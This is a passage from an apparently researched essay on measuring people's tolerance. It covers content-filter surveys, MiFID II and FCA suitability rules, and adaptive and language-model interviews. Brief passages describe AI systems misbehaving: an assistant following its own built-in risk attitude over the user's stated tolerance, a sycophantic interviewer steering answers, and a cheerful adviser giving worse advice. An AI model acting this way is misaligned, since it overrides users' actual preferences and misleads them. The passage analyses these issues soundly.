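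Many people want personal controls. In *Do Users Want Platform Moderation or Individual Control?* (2023), Jhaver and Zhang surveyed a nationally representative sample of 984 American adults about hate speech, sexually explicit content and violent content. For hate speech, 52.4 percent preferred a personal setting to the platform's default moderation. But people who want a control may not use it. One of the 24 interviewees said he was usually too tired after work to click through detailed options, and another said that customizing filters would spoil what was supposed to be fun. Platforms know how many of their users have ever changed a content setting, and publishing those numbers would show how well the settings can measure tolerance.

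Some sensitivities don't fit on a severity scale. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?*, interviewed 12 people who found ordinary content distressing because of phobias, trauma or events in their lives. For a woman who had recently had a miscarriage, friends' pregnancy announcements were painful. No toxicity classifier would score these posts highly, so even the strictest threshold would not have hidden them.

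Platform controls did little to help these people. One woman with a phobia of centipedes said that Reddit's "not safe for work" tag could mean anything. Another participant found that asking TikTok to show less of something tended to bring more of it. Their limits also changed from day to day. The woman with the centipede phobia followed and unfollowed forums depending on her "risk tolerance level for the day". Rashed and Jahanbakhsh recruited people with unusual sensitivities, so the interviews don't show how common such problems are, but they suggest a stored threshold should be easy to change. The researchers' filter lets users describe what they want to avoid in their own words, for a day, a week or indefinitely.

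A user's limits may also differ between parts of a platform. *Take the Power Back* (2026), a paper on activists who face hate speech on Instagram, gives the example of someone who wants certain words filtered from their news feed but not from their direct messages.

### Four responses to an offensive comment

When Pat calls a comment toxic, she is describing the comment. She may also feel hurt by it, want it hidden from her own feed, or want the platform to remove it for everyone. A personal filter acts on her wish to hide it, but the strictness models use descriptions such as "toxic", and many surveys are about removal. Answers often differ depending on which of these people are asked about.

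Kumar and colleagues asked three of the four questions. Participants did not want to see 37 percent of the comments they called at least slightly toxic, but were willing to see the rest. When they wanted a comment hidden from themselves, they wanted it removed for everyone about 70 percent of the time. Thirty percent of participants would not have removed any comment for everyone, and about a tenth of that group had rated at least one comment "extremely toxic".

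The interviews address the missing question of whether people were hurt. The woman who had the miscarriage was hurt by posts she did not consider offensive. One person Jhaver and colleagues interviewed was troubled by a beheading video but would not have wanted it filtered out, because he might hear about such things at a party anyway. Someone in the other set of interviews wanted to avoid certain subjects without stopping others from discussing them.

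People can recognize that a post is severe without wanting it removed. *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media* (2024), by Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues, shows this most clearly. In the first study, 5,130 Americans each saw one post that was neutral, politely critical, rude, intolerant or threatening, depending on their group. All but the neutral posts targeted LGBTQ people, billionaires or a truck driver with Christian bumper stickers. Participants then chose whether the platform should leave the post alone, add a warning label, show it to fewer people, remove it or suspend the account.

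Participants most often described the rude posts as uncivil, the intolerant ones as intolerant and the threats as threatening. Yet compared with polite criticism, rudeness and intolerance each raised support for any action, even a warning label, by only about 19 percentage points, while threats raised it by 42 points.

The response also depended on the target. About 52 percent of participants wanted the platform to remove a post or suspend the account when the post threatened to punch LGBTQ people in the face. Only about 14 percent wanted this when the target was the Christian driver, and more than half wanted the platform to do nothing. A second study of 3,734 people, using posts that attacked Democrats or Republicans, found a similar pattern, with threats raising support for action by 52 points. Participants did not demand much more moderation when the victim belonged to their own party.

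Other surveys find more support for restrictions. The University of Oxford's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms, global survey shows* reports that most people, including most Americans, want platforms to restrict physical threats and defamation. The question asked may explain part of the difference, since it is easy to support restrictions on "threats" in general, but a person who sees one crude post may doubt that its author means it. Support also depends on the action proposed. In *User Attitudes to Content Moderation in Web Search* (Urman, Hannak and Makhortykh, 2023), a survey of 398 American adults, warnings about misleading or offensive search results had the most support and complete removal the least.

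Views about removing offensive content also reflect beliefs about free speech and harm to others, which are weak evidence of what a person can stand to read. In Jhaver and Zhang's survey, people who thought such content harms others were less likely to prefer personal settings to platform-wide moderation, while supporters of free speech were more likely to prefer them.

Suppose Pat sets up a content filter by saying whether each of ten insulting posts should be allowed online. She believes strongly in free speech and says yes to all ten. The filter would record a very high tolerance, although she might not want any of them in her feed. A better setup would have her say whether she wants each post hidden from her, and would show her a few of the same posts again some weeks later to check whether her answers change.

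## What have financial regulators required of firms that must assess risk tolerance?

Investment firms have had a legal duty to work out their clients' risk tolerance for decades. If Pat asks an adviser where to put her savings, the adviser must find out how much risk she will accept before recommending anything. Regulators have written detailed rules on how to ask and have inspected the questionnaires firms use.

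### The duty under Article 25(2)

The EU's main rules are in the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), which has applied since January 2018. Article 25(2) requires firms that give investment advice or manage a client's portfolio to carry out a suitability assessment, which checks that a product fits the client. The firm must ask about the client's knowledge and experience of investing, her financial situation (including her ability to bear losses), and her objectives (including her risk tolerance). A firm that doesn't have this information cannot give advice.

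The article treats risk tolerance and risk capacity as separate limits. Suppose Matt has €50,000 and needs €45,000 of it next year for the down payment on a home. He says he would accept a loss of 30 percent, or €15,000, but he can lose only €5,000 before he has to give up the home. A fund that could easily fall by 20 percent in a year is within his tolerance but beyond his capacity, so an adviser should not recommend it. Pat has the same savings and no plans for them, but she would not accept a loss of more than 5 percent, so the fund is unsuitable for her too because it exceeds her tolerance.

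The duty applies only when the firm recommends the investment or makes the decision for the client. If Matt picks the fund himself and asks a broker to buy it, the broker doesn't have to ask about his risk tolerance. At most, the broker has to check whether he knows enough to understand the product, and if he doesn't, it can warn him and still place the order. Matt can therefore buy a fund that advisers aren't allowed to recommend to him because it is too risky.

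In its *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national supervisors, explains how firms should meet the duty. The guidelines apply to both human advisers and robo-advisers. National supervisors must report whether they follow the guidelines and give reasons if they don't, and firms must make every effort to comply.

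### The firm decides what is suitable

Under paragraph 14, a firm should not give clients the impression that the client decides whether an investment is suitable, or ask them to confirm that it is. Disclaimers don't change this. If a client signs an agreement limiting the firm's responsibility for the assessment, ESMA considers the agreement a breach of the rules.

Pat is still the authority on her own preferences, so if she says she would accept a 10 percent loss, the firm has to take that seriously. But the firm is responsible for turning her answer into a risk class and for knowing how far each fund could fall. If it recommends a fund that could lose 40 percent, it can't defend itself by citing a box she ticked.

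Firms also have to explain why they are asking. A firm offering robo-advice should tell clients that their answers directly affect what it recommends, and whether the questionnaire is its only source of information. It should also explain how much humans are involved, whether clients can ask to speak to one, and when it will update their information. These explanations may also improve the answers, because clients who think the questionnaire is a formality have little reason to answer carefully.

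How much information a firm must collect depends on the service. It should ask for more if the product is complex or risky, or if the client is inexperienced or vulnerable. It can ask for less if the client wants advice on only a small part of her savings. Under paragraph 35, however, a firm that collects less information must still give the client the same level of protection.

A firm may assume that professional clients have the necessary knowledge and experience. It may usually assume that some of them, such as large institutions, can also bear the losses. It still has to learn their objectives, because it can't tell from clients' expertise how much risk they want to take.

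### Questions that should not steer the answer

Paragraph 22 covers questionnaire design. The language should be clear and not too technical. The layout, including fonts and line spacing, should not push clients toward an answer. Firms should think carefully about the order of their questions and avoid asking about several things in one question. They should generally not let clients skip questions, especially those about their finances.

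In the trial by Yan and colleagues, the order of the answers affected users' risk class. This suggests that the rule is hard to satisfy, because some answer has to come first. A supervisor can easily object to a questionnaire that prints the riskiest answer in bold, but it is less clear what a neutral list would look like. A firm could test its questionnaire by giving different versions to different clients and comparing how many end up in each class. The guidelines don't require this, although under paragraph 49 firms should make sure that their tools are fit for purpose.

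The advice against letting clients skip questions has a drawback. If Pat leaves out her income, the firm can ask again. But if she has never thought about how large a loss she would accept, a compulsory question makes her invent an answer, and the firm can't tell it from a considered one. An "I don't know" option would be more informative, provided someone followed it up.

### Asking about losses instead of comfort

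ESMA tells firms in paragraph 44 not to rely too much on clients' self-assessment, and in paragraph 46 it suggests replacements for five common questions. The last column of the table below addresses whether a firm could check the answers.

| Subject | Question to avoid | What to do instead | Can the firm check the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk and return | Do you understand how they are related? | Show good and bad scenarios | Partly, by testing understanding |
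| Product knowledge | Do you know enough about this product? | Set a multiple-choice question | Yes, it has a right answer |
| Experience | Do you feel experienced enough? | Ask what the client has traded, how often and how recently | Yes, against trading records |
| Finances | Do you have enough money to invest? | Ask about income and debts | Yes, against payslips and statements |
| Risk tolerance | Are you comfortable with risk? | Ask what loss the client would accept over a given period | No |

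The firm replaces an opinion with something closer to a fact for the first four subjects, but for risk tolerance it replaces one stated preference with another. Pat may say she would accept a 20 percent loss and then sell everything after a 10 percent fall. Answers to the loss question also depend on how it is presented, as Yan and colleagues found when they reversed the order of its options.

Paragraph 48 says that firms should avoid self-assessment of risk tolerance and take the client's perception of risk into account. It suggests using graphs, percentages or sums of money to ask what the client would choose when the outcome is uncertain, or how she would react if her portfolio lost value. Research only weakly supports this preference for hypothetical choices. In the Dutch data from Bokern and colleagues, simple self-ratings predicted behavior better than choices between lotteries did.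 However, the researchers did not test questions about a fall in the person's own portfolio, which are closer to the decision Pat will face than an abstract lottery is.

Asking Pat how large a loss she would accept also makes it easier to check how the firm uses her answer, though it may not measure her tolerance any better. If she names 10 percent as her limit, she and a supervisor can both compare that figure with the fund's past losses. The firm could make almost any portfolio fit her answer if she only called herself "fairly comfortable" with risk.

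### Answers filled in from past transactions

A bank that already holds Matt's trading records could fill in the questionnaire's questions about his knowledge and experience for him. Paragraph 47 allows this only if the firm uses information that is fully objective, relevant and reliable, and Matt can review each answer and correct or complete it. The firm should not predict his experience from assumptions.

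If the records show that Matt bought shares in twelve companies last year, the bank can enter that as trading experience. Entering "high risk tolerance" would be a much larger step, because the purchases don't objectively establish it. He may have used a small part of his wealth, or followed a friend's advice without realizing how far the shares could fall. Data protection law separately limits how the bank can reuse these records.

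The right to correct an answer helps only if clients use it. Someone who clicks through permission prompts without reading them may accept a prefilled form the same way. For an important question, the firm could show Matt the evidence but leave the field blank, so he has to enter an answer himself.

### Contradictory answers and well-timed changes

Under paragraph 51 of ESMA's guidelines, firms should look at all of a client's answers together and contact her if they contradict each other. ESMA's examples are a client who has little knowledge but an aggressive attitude to risk, and one who is cautious but has ambitious investment goals. A robo-adviser can warn the client while she fills in the form, or flag the answers for an employee to follow up.

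The cautious client with ambitious goals may have answered sincerely and without a typing error, since most people would like high returns without much risk. Her answers conflict because no product offers both, so the adviser has to explain the trade-off and ask which matters more to her.

Other contradictions come from noise. Suppose a firm asks the general risk question twice, the answers have a reliability of 0.61, and scores vary between people with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the errors are independent and nobody's tolerance changes, the difference between a client's two answers has a standard deviation of

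2 × √(2 × (1 − 0.61)) ≈ 1.8 points

On a scale of whole numbers, about 16 percent of clients would then give answers at least three points apart. A firm that flagged such gaps would contact about one client in six, even though none of them had lied or changed their mind. If the system only tells clients that their answers don't match, many will probably change one to make the warning disappear, which would make the form consistent but not necessarily more accurate.

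Firms that have an ongoing relationship with a client should also review her information regularly, and more often if her profile gives her access to riskier products. Reaching retirement age, for example, might trigger a review. When new information changes her profile, the firm should tell her whether the new one is riskier or more conservative.

Paragraph 58 deals with profile updates that may serve the firm rather than the client. Suppose Matt's profile is "balanced" on Monday. On Tuesday his adviser encourages him to retake the questionnaire, and he comes out as "aggressive", though nothing in his life has changed. On Thursday the adviser recommends a fund that only aggressive clients may buy, and the fund's manager pays the firm a commission. ESMA suggests that firms check for profiles that change too often, soon after an earlier change, or in the days before a recommended investment,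 and refer such cases to their control staff.

Clients may also game the questionnaire without any encouragement. If only the top class may buy the riskiest products, as in the Chinese service, anyone who wants those products has a reason to overstate their risk tolerance. Even a client who answers honestly could reach the top class by mistake if she retakes the questionnaire enough times. If each attempt has a 20 percent probability of putting her there, three independent attempts have a probability of 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent, of doing so at least once. If the firm stores only the latest result and she stops once she reaches the top class, her record looks the same as that of a client who belongs there.

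Limiting retakes would reduce this problem but make real mistakes harder to correct. It would be better for firms to keep every result with its date. They could publish how often clients retake the questionnaire, how often their risk class rises, and how often they then buy a product previously closed to them.

### The American and British versions

In the United States, the rules depend on who gives the advice. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, requires brokers under Rule 2111 to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation suits the customer. The customer's profile includes risk tolerance, along with age, other investments, financial situation, tax status, time horizon and need for cash. Since June 2020, a stricter Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, Regulation Best Interest, has covered brokers' recommendations to retail customers. Brokers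 must still consider the same kind of profile, but they must also act in the customer's best interest and may not put their own interests first.

FINRA's 2012 guidance describes risk tolerance as a customer's ability and willingness to lose some or all of an investment in return for a chance of higher gains. MiFID II treats ability and willingness separately. On a single scale, Matt's high willingness and low ability could average out to a moderate score, but he might lose the home even with a moderate fund. Brokers should still notice the problem, because the rule separately lists his financial situation, time horizon and need for cash.

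Robo-advisers in the United States generally register as investment advisers, which have a fiduciary duty to serve the client's best interest. In February 2017, SEC staff published guidance on how this duty applies to them. The staff suggested that firms consider whether the questionnaire collects enough information, whether its questions are clear, and whether the service deals with inconsistent answers. ESMA lists nearly the same points in paragraph 32, including the suggestion to use pop-up explanations. SEC staff also suggested that when a client chooses a different portfolio from the one recommended, the firm explain why it considers its recommendation more appropriate.

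Britain kept the MiFID II duty in its own rulebook after leaving the EU, and its regulators have particularly emphasized capacity for loss, which corresponds closely to risk capacity. An adviser who has established that Matt is willing to take risk must therefore still assess how much he can afford to lose.

### What inspections and portfolios show

The Financial Services Authority, then the British regulator, examined 11 risk-profiling tools for its 2011 guidance, *Assessing suitability*. Nine had weaknesses that could produce flawed results, such as giving too much weight to particular answers. The regulator also criticized firms that had no reliable way to identify clients who should keep their money in cash because they were unwilling or unable to lose any of it. Firms have probably replaced many of those tools since, but the review shows that a firm can meet a duty to ask about risk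 tolerance with a questionnaire that doesn't measure it well.

In a joint 2020 exercise on suitability, reported in July 2021, ESMA and the national supervisors found that firms generally complied with older requirements, such as having procedures for understanding clients and products. They found more problems with newer requirements, including the duties to compare the cost and complexity of similar products and to weigh the costs and benefits of switching investments. Because these findings concern compliance, they can't show whether a client rated "balanced" would have received the same rating a month later.

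*Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2017) used client records from Canadian firms, which must also learn about a client's risk tolerance before giving advice. Client characteristics, including risk tolerance, age, investment horizon and financial knowledge, explained about 12 percent of the variation in the share of clients' portfolios held in risky assets. Adding the adviser's identity raised the figure to about 30 percent.

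Cautious clients may seek out cautious advisers, which would make the advisers look more influential than they are. The researchers therefore followed individual clients who changed advisers, and found that the advisers still made a substantial difference. An adviser's own portfolio also strongly predicted the clients' portfolios. Many advisers seem to recommend what they would buy for themselves, whoever the client is.

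Noisy questionnaires alone probably do not explain the low figure of 12 percent. If true tolerance fully determined each portfolio, and the recorded scores were as reliable as the self-reports in the large surveys, those scores alone would explain about 61 percent of the variation. Tolerance should not be the only influence on a portfolio, but the 12 percent already includes variation explained by age, investment horizon and knowledge, so advisers probably made limited use of what they had recorded.

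This evidence doesn't show what would happen without the duty. Advisers might recommend even less suitable products, and clients would have less to rely on when they complained. The Canadian findings suggest that collecting a person's risk tolerance doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. An AI assistant could fail in the same way if it stored Pat's answers but followed its language model's built-in risk attitude. A developer can test for this more easily than a regulator can, by giving the assistant the same task many times, changing only the user's recorded tolerance, and checking whether its decisions change.

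### Where the rules stand at the end of 2026

The EU came close to revising its rules in 2026. The Retail Investment Strategy, a package meant to encourage ordinary people to invest, included a directive on investor protection. In *The illusion of the finish line* (Stepnitzka, 2026), an official of the fund industry association EFAMA complained in July that the package would make the rules more complex. He also noted that the authorities had not yet worked out how a planned "suitability-light" regime would operate. He and most other observers expected the remaining votes to be formalities.

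In November, however, the European Parliament rejected the agreed text of the directive. It adopted a separate regulation on key information documents, meant to make the risks, costs and expected returns of products easier to see. According to the *Plenary round-up* (2026) by Parliament's research service (EPRS), the directive is now with the Council, which represents the member states. The existing duty under Article 25(2) continues to apply until a new text is agreed.

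Rhein-Zeitung's *EU-Parlament stimmt gegen neue Schutzregeln für Kleinanleger* (2026) reports that some members objected to too much bureaucracy and others to too little protection. Mulder (2026), in *EU Friday*, a newsletter critical of the fund industry, writes that EFAMA had asked members to reject the directive because firms selling across borders would face different rules from different supervisors. The investor group BETTER FINANCE thought that even the weakened compromise was better than the existing rules. The dispute was mainly about costs, commissions and value for money, and nobody seems to have rejected the directive because of how firms measure risk tolerance.

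In March 2026, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) proposed merging two sets of suitability rules into one. *CP26/10* (2026) also proposed a single concept of "attitude to risk" and would require firms to consider "sufficient" rather than "necessary" information. Firms would no longer have to review every ongoing client's suitability once a year, and could instead time reviews to suit the client's needs. They would still have to consider a client's ability to bear losses, but could do so proportionately.

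On December 2, 2026, the FCA published final rules in *PS26/27* (2026) that are meant to encourage limited scope advice. Most of them take effect on June 2, 2027. *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower advice on single money decisions* (Wraight, 2026) describes this advice as a personal recommendation on one decision instead of a full review of someone's finances. The FCA expects the changes to help firms reach hundreds of thousands more people.

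The FCA also issued the *Joint Statement on Limited Scope and Ongoing Advice* with the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints between customers and firms. Under the statement, firms don't have to use complex psychometric tools or detailed questionnaires to assess attitude to risk. The method should be proportionate to the advice and the client. If a firm follows the rules and clearly explains that its advice is limited, the Ombudsman will generally not treat the approach as unfair, though it will still judge each complaint individually.

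The evidence on measurement supports part of this change. A long questionnaire isn't necessarily a good one, and a single question about willingness to take risks predicts behavior about as well as anything researchers have tried. But shorter questionnaires are usually noisier. If one question has a reliability of 0.61, the average of three equally good questions with independent errors would have a reliability of

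3 × 0.61 / (1 + 2 × 0.61) ≈ 0.82

Two more questions take Pat perhaps half a minute. In practice the gain would be smaller, because someone who misunderstands one question will often misunderstand the next. Even so, a firm can drop its 40-question psychometric test without relying on just one answer.

The FCA also has to consider people who get no professional advice. If a full assessment costs more than Pat is willing to pay, she may leave her savings in cash or follow a stranger's tips on social media, without anyone measuring her risk tolerance. A rougher, cheaper assessment could serve her better than none.

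Regulators have so far mostly applied existing duties to generative AI. In May 2024, ESMA stated that firms using AI in investment services remain bound by MiFID II and that their management remains responsible for the results. FINRA told its members in June 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to other tools. If a bank's chatbot recommends a fund to Pat, the bank therefore has the same duty to assess her as if an employee had recommended it. A general-purpose chatbot that she consults on her own is a harder case, because there may be no investment firm involved. In March 2025, ESMA warned retail investors about relying on such tools for investment decisions.

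### What AI developers can borrow

The rule on suspicious profile changes would transfer well to AI agents. Suppose a coding agent tries to delete a folder, its safeguard blocks the action, and it asks Matt whether to allow such deletions from now on. Matt wants to finish his task, so if he agrees, he may be showing impatience more than a lasting change in tolerance. The developer could treat his answer as permission for this one deletion and ask about the permanent setting later, when no task is waiting on it. It could also monitor how often users loosen a threshold right after a block.

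Separating tolerance from capacity would also be useful for AI agents, which can sometimes check capacity more easily than an adviser can. Before deleting Matt's files, an agent can check whether a backup exists. If there is none, the agent has a reason to ask first, however much risk Matt says he will accept.

Developers could also adopt the principle that the firm remains responsible for matching the product to the customer. Matt can say that he accepts some risk to his files, but he can't be expected to know what an unfamiliar command will do. A general warning that he uses the agent at his own risk would not make a dangerous command suitable for him. Offering adjustable settings does not by itself place AI companies under this duty. The argument for adopting the principle is that the developer, like the investment firm, knows much more about the product than the user does.

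Other parts of the system depend on features of investments that many AI decisions lack. A loss of 10 percent means the same thing for every fund, and firms can compare a client's limit with years of price data. A deleted file, a leaked password and an embarrassing email have no common unit. Offensive content is even harder to measure. Although Pat can name the largest loss she would accept in euros, she can't interpret "a severity of 0.4" until she has seen examples.

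Financial mistakes are also easier to repair. If a firm recommends an unsuitable fund, an ombudsman can estimate what the client lost and order the firm to repay it. If a filter shows Pat a video she finds deeply distressing, a payment won't undo the experience, and the right amount would be hard to determine.

Investment losses also fall mostly on the client who accepted the risk. When Matt's fund loses value, his family may suffer too, but strangers usually don't. If he lets an agent work on a customer database and the agent publishes the records, most of the harm falls on customers who never answered a questionnaire. His tolerance can't justify exposing them to that risk, even if the developer measured it perfectly.

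An adviser may make only a few recommendations to a client each year, which leaves time to contact her about every serious contradiction. A coding agent can face hundreds of decisions in an afternoon. If it questioned Matt each time his approvals seemed inconsistent with his stated tolerance, he would soon answer those questions without reading them, too.

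## Does a conversation with an AI elicit tolerance better than a form?

Investment firms usually give every client the same questionnaire. If Pat says at the start that she could not bear to lose money, she may still have to answer a later question about how she would feel about a 40 percent fall. An interviewer could skip that question, or ask about a 5 percent fall instead.

An AI interviewer can also take its examples from Pat's own plans. It could ask her to judge a 50-minute connection on the way to her sister's wedding instead of an imaginary lottery. If she says she hates risk but would book that connection, the interviewer can ask her why right away. It can check whether she understands "a 20 percent chance" by asking how many of ten such trips she would expect to go wrong.

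The evidence is strongest for the benefit of choosing each question in light of earlier answers, and that doesn't require a language model.

### One round of adaptive questioning

*Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2018) describes a procedure that selects lottery questions this way. The same steps would work for flights. Suppose the assistant thinks Pat's threshold for missing a connection is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. It can ask whether she would book a connection with a 20, 40 or 60 percent chance of failure, with the same number of hours at stake each time. Suppose also that 10 percent of people's answers contradict their real threshold.

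The assistant first works out how likely Pat is to say yes to each question. The probability is 70 percent for the 20 percent risk, 50 percent for the 40 percent risk and 30 percent for the 60 percent risk. It learns most from the answer it is least able to predict, so it asks about the 40 percent risk. In bits, the expected gain from a question is

*H*(*p*) − *H*(0.1), where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

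and *p* is the probability of a yes. The question about the 40 percent risk has an expected gain of 0.53 bits, compared with 0.41 for each of the others.

Pat says no. The assistant multiplies the probability of each threshold by the chance that someone with that threshold would say no. For a threshold of 0.3, this is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, and for 0.5 it is 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. The four products add up to 0.5, so dividing each by 0.5 gives new probabilities of 45 percent for 0.3 and 5 percent for 0.5.

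The question about the 20 percent risk is now the hardest to predict, so the assistant asks it next, and Pat says yes.

| Possible threshold | At the start | After "no" to a 40% risk | After "yes" to a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | 45% | 8% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 45% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 5% | 8% |

The assistant can stop after a fixed number of questions or once one threshold is likely enough.

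Suppose Pat misread the first question and said yes. Some simpler adaptive methods rule out part of the range after every answer, so they would permanently exclude 0.3. This method would still give 0.3 a 5 percent chance, and four correct answers to well-chosen questions would raise that to about 81 percent. It can recover from one mistaken answer, but not from a misunderstanding that affects every answer.

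Chapman and colleagues replace the fixed error rate with a formula in which people make more mistakes when two options are almost equally good. The probability of choosing the better option is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*μ*(*V*₁ − *V*₂)))

where *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the values of the better and worse options to that person, and *μ* is how consistently the person chooses. The program estimates *μ* for each person along with their attitudes to risk and loss. It can therefore give less weight to the answers of someone who chooses erratically.

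The starting probabilities matter most when the interview is short. Earlier experiments that used this method, mostly on students, found that the typical participant weighed losses about twice as heavily as gains, but the typical person in a representative American survey weighed them about equally. An assistant that based its starting probabilities on the students would overestimate how heavily most users weigh losses. Chapman and colleagues started with equal probabilities across a wide range, and found in simulations that this was nearly as good for choosing questions as knowing the true distribution.

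### Are adaptive questions more accurate, or just quicker?

Chapman and colleagues first tested the method on 10,000 simulated people whose attitudes they knew. Its estimates of risk aversion were off by an average of 21 percent after 10 questions and 15 percent after 20. Estimates from standard price lists were off by 37 percent. This test favors the adaptive method because the simulated people made choices and mistakes according to the formulas the method assumes.

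The researchers also used the real choices of 120 students who had each answered 140 lottery questions. Twenty well-chosen questions gave about as much information as 50 in random order. They treated the estimate from all 140 answers as the truth, so the test shows that the method can shorten a long questionnaire, but not that the long questionnaire was accurate.

They then gave 10 adaptive questions about risk to 2,000 Americans and surveyed 1,465 of them again about six months later. The adaptive questions produced more stable estimates than price lists did. They were also quicker to answer, especially for people with lower cognitive ability, who took longest over the price lists.

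*Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences* (Toubia, Johnson and colleagues, 2013) compared adaptive questions with price lists in a randomized experiment. Participants first said how much they would pay for each of eight gambles. One group then answered 16 adaptive questions, while another completed three price lists with 35 rows in total. The researchers used these responses to predict the amounts each person had given for the gambles. The typical error was $8.40 with the adaptive questions and $12.83 with the price lists, and both methods took about three minutes. The researchers did not retest anyone, and they checked the predictions only against preferences stated in the same session.

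The choice of questions may not explain all of that improvement. Toubia and colleagues scored the adaptive group with a statistical model that also drew on other participants' answers, but they calculated the price-list scores from each person's answers alone. In a parallel experiment on patience, they used the same kind of model for both groups. The two methods were equally accurate, but 20 adaptive questions took 2.4 minutes on average, while 75 fixed choices took 4.0 minutes. The evidence that adaptive questions save time is therefore stronger than the evidence that they improve accuracy.

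A form can choose each question based on earlier answers without using AI. Toubia and colleagues calculated every possible path through their 16 questions in advance and stored the results in a table of 65,535 rows, where a website can look up the next question.

Both research teams measured attitudes to lotteries, and those attitudes predict everyday behavior poorly. But a developer could use the same method to choose sample flights, or sample posts for a content filter. The filter could start with a mildly rude post and show a worse one only if Pat accepted the first, which would spare sensitive users the most upsetting examples. The developer would have to check that starting with mild posts did not lower people's thresholds.

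People could also game an adaptive questionnaire by giving false early answers to get better offers later. Toubia and colleagues think this is more of a problem in theory than in practice, especially if people don't know how the program chooses its questions. But an investor who retakes a questionnaire several times could learn how it works.

### Letting a language model ask the questions

A language model can write new questions instead of choosing from a list. In an early experiment by Li, Tamkin and colleagues (*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, 2023), GPT-4 interviewed people for up to five minutes about which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Depending on the group, GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions or made up cases for the person to judge. It then predicted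 the person's answers to new cases. Other participants wrote a description of their preferences or, for the articles only, labeled examples from an existing collection. In total, 388 people took part.

Li and colleagues compared the predictions with each person's own judgments of the new cases, which is a good standard for a personal filter. The interviews led to better predictions than written descriptions in 6 of 10 comparisons, and in 7 of 10 on a measure that also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions beat written descriptions every time, although some of the differences could have been due to chance. For articles, interviews also did better than labeling existing examples, the method in the experiment most like a fixed form. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a description. They did not answer the same questions again weeks later, so the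 experiment did not test whether their answers would stay the same.

Concrete cases can reveal exceptions that people forget when they state a general rule. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". Pat might similarly say that she never wants a connection shorter than two hours, forgetting the small airport where she always changes planes in 40 minutes. An interviewer could discover this exception by describing such a trip.

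None of the three subjects was risk or offense. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) came closer by testing AI interviews about investments. Sixty participants each read short descriptions of imaginary investors and played those roles in conversations with an AI adviser. The researchers had built three preferences into each role, and these served as the correct answers. A human expert also conducted nine interviews.

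| Investor role | Preferences the human expert identified | Preferences the AI identified |
|---|---|---|
| Interested in growth and healthcare | 78% | 78% |
| Cautious, wants regular income | 89% | 82% |
| Takes risks on undervalued companies | 89% | 53% |

Random guessing would have scored 50 percent, so the AI learned almost nothing about the risk-taking investor. It may not have misjudged risk tolerance, though, because the role also included preferences for certain types of stock, and some participants confused those types. The AI also sometimes recorded preferences that participants had not expressed, especially when their answers were uncertain or contradictory. It used Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and today's best models would probably make fewer such errors. But participants would still confuse investment terms unless the interviewer noticed the confusion and explained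 the terms.

The participants were role-playing, so the experiment tested whether an AI could extract a preference they had just read about, not whether it could help people work out their own tolerance. The experiment also had no retest and no fixed questionnaire.

### Feeling understood

In the second half of the experiment, participants discussed four stocks with the AI and ranked them. Takayanagi and colleagues compared each ranking with an expert's ranking for the same investor role. When the AI gave advice without using the interview, the average correlation was 0.11. When it used a profile that captured most of the investor's preferences, the correlation was 0.48. With a poor profile it was −0.23, so the advice tended to lead participants toward stocks the expert had ranked lower.

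Participants could not tell these advisers apart. They gave the statement "the advisor understands my needs" an average of 5.76 out of 7 when the adviser ignored the interview and 5.72 when it used the results. In another comparison, they were more willing to reuse a cheerful adviser than a careful one, although rankings after talking to the cheerful one were further from the expert's. A company that judged interviewers by user satisfaction could therefore choose the worse one.

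A better test would randomly assign people to a well-designed form or an AI interview about their tolerance, and question them again a few weeks later. The researchers could then check which method better predicted the flights people booked or the posts they hid, provided the assistant had not influenced those choices.

### How the interviewer can change the answer

The wording of a form can bias the answers, but it does so in the same way for everyone who sees that version. An AI may ask Matt whether he is "comfortable with a tight connection" and ask Pat whether she is "worried about missing her flight". The difference between their answers would then partly reflect the wording. As with a questionnaire, a developer could detect this by giving users different versions of the question at random.

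Li and colleagues looked for a similar effect by comparing the later judgments of people GPT-4 had interviewed with those of people who had written descriptions. About the same share of each group said yes to each test case. This is some evidence against a shift in one direction, but opposite shifts could cancel out, for example if an interviewer made cautious people more cautious and bold people bolder.

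That could happen because language models tend to agree with their users. Suppose the assistant thinks Pat's threshold is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5, and she refuses a 40 percent risk. With a 10 percent error rate, her refusal raises the probability that her threshold is 0.3 to 90 percent. The assistant replies, "So you like to play it safe," and Pat refuses a second, similar connection. If the assistant treats the two answers as independent, it becomes almost 99 percent sure. But if Pat refused only to be consistent with the assistant's description of her, the second answer adds no evidence and the probability should stay at 90 percent. The assistant should therefore avoid describing Pat's character until it has finished asking questions.

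A model's own attitude to risk may also matter. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) gave 50 language models five kinds of risk test, repeating each task 100 times. Some models invested everything in a risky asset, while others invested almost nothing, and each was fairly consistent across tasks. Further training several models to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more cautious. A 10 percent increase in a model's ethics score lowered its willingness to take risks by 2 to 8 percent. The caution persisted even when prompts told the models to be more risk-loving.

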